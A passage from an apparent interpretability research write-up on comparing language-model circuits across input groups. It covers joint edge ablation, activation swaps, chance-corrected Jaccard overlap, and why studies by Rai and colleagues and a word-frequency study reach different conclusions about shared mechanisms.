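| 4 | Both groups suffer equally | The edges do shared work |
| 4 | Neither group suffers | The edges are dispensable, or other parts replace them |
| 5 | Swaps work equally well within and between groups | The groups represent the copied information in the same way at that point |
| 5 | Swaps work only within groups | The groups represent it differently at that point |

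Transfer failures in both directions and damage limited to one group are together strong evidence that the groups use different mechanisms, though no single result is conclusive. The comparison with random groups matters because they sometimes appear to use different mechanisms too, as they did for two of the seven pairs in the clustering experiments.

Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance, which depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain half of a network's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.33. If the measured index is 0.40, the chance-corrected value is (0.40 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.1. For two circuits that each contain 1% of the edges, the expected index is only about 0.005, so a measured index of 0.40 would be much further above chance.

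It is important to ablate the edges together in step 4. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core edges from GPT-2, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. If they had tested only single edges, none of the three would have seemed to matter. It also helps to repeat the ablation with a second kind of replacement value, if the network still performs the task well enough to show a difference.

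Step 5 works best when different mechanisms would produce different answers, as in the entity-retrieval experiment described earlier. Such a test can identify the mechanism, whereas a swap just before the output mainly compares how the answers are written. Swapping at several layers can also show where two groups begin to share a representation.

All of these comparisons should stay within one model. When the frequency study pooled circuits from all five models, the share of the network's edges that a circuit contained had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its edges common to all bands. Within a single model, the correlation averaged only 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between the models, so it is not evidence about the bands.

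The full procedure can require a lot of compute. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task, including the search for suitable thresholds, took about 736 GPU hours. A researcher with limited compute could use a faster attribution method for the first three steps and reserve the last two for groups that fail to transfer.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds no reliable evidence that different inputs use different mechanisms, whereas Rai and colleagues argue that a single task often involves several. These findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies varied different things. The first study replaced common words with rare ones, which leaves the copying rule, the sentence structure and the position of the answer unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues varied syntax, complexity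 and domain. Adding a third person to a story or asking about a different object in a list can change the steps the model needs.

The results agree where the tasks are similar, since the repeated-sequence circuits that Rai and colleagues tested all transferred in both directions. For the 160M model, the frequency study also removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts. The circuits for the short and long prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.54, but they transferred almost perfectly.

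The studies also interpret one-way transfer differently. In the 1.4B Pythia model, circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were 71.7% accurate on the two lower-frequency bands, compared with an average of about 83% for the lower-frequency bands' own circuits. Circuits from the lower-frequency bands did slightly better on the higher-frequency bands than those bands' own circuits. This would probably count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' test, although they measure faithfulness instead of accuracy.

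The frequency study attributes the asymmetry to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had about a fifth more edges and contained most of the edges in the other circuits. This explanation doesn't directly apply to the 86 one-way pairs found by Rai and colleagues, who gave every circuit the same share of the model's edges. But a fixed size can create a similar problem if one variant needs more edges than another. One-way transfer is compatible with a shared mechanism in both studies, so the disagreement concerns only the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

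Whether two groups appear to use different mechanisms also depends on the level of detail, since unrelated tasks can share most of their components but few of their neurons. In an extreme case, Li and Subramani found that Gemma-2's component circuits for Boolean logic and for supplying a name were identical. When they built circuits from single neurons instead, the circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of exam questions.

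Edges lie between these levels, and they can also hide differences. ACC++ found that the same attention head in GPT-2 received different signals depending on the order of the names, which a list of edges may not show. The frequency study and Rai and colleagues each gave every edge a single score for the whole prompt, so neither could detect two groups using the same edge at different positions. A follow-up check in the frequency study found slight differences in where the bands used their shared edges, but the study did not test whether these differences affected the output.

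The most useful next experiment would be to run the last two steps of the procedure on the seven pairs that failed in both directions. If removing one variant's edges damaged only that variant, and swaps in the middle layers worked within variants but not between them, the case that the variants use different mechanisms would be much stronger. If removing the edges damaged both variants equally, the failures would more likely come from the circuit search.
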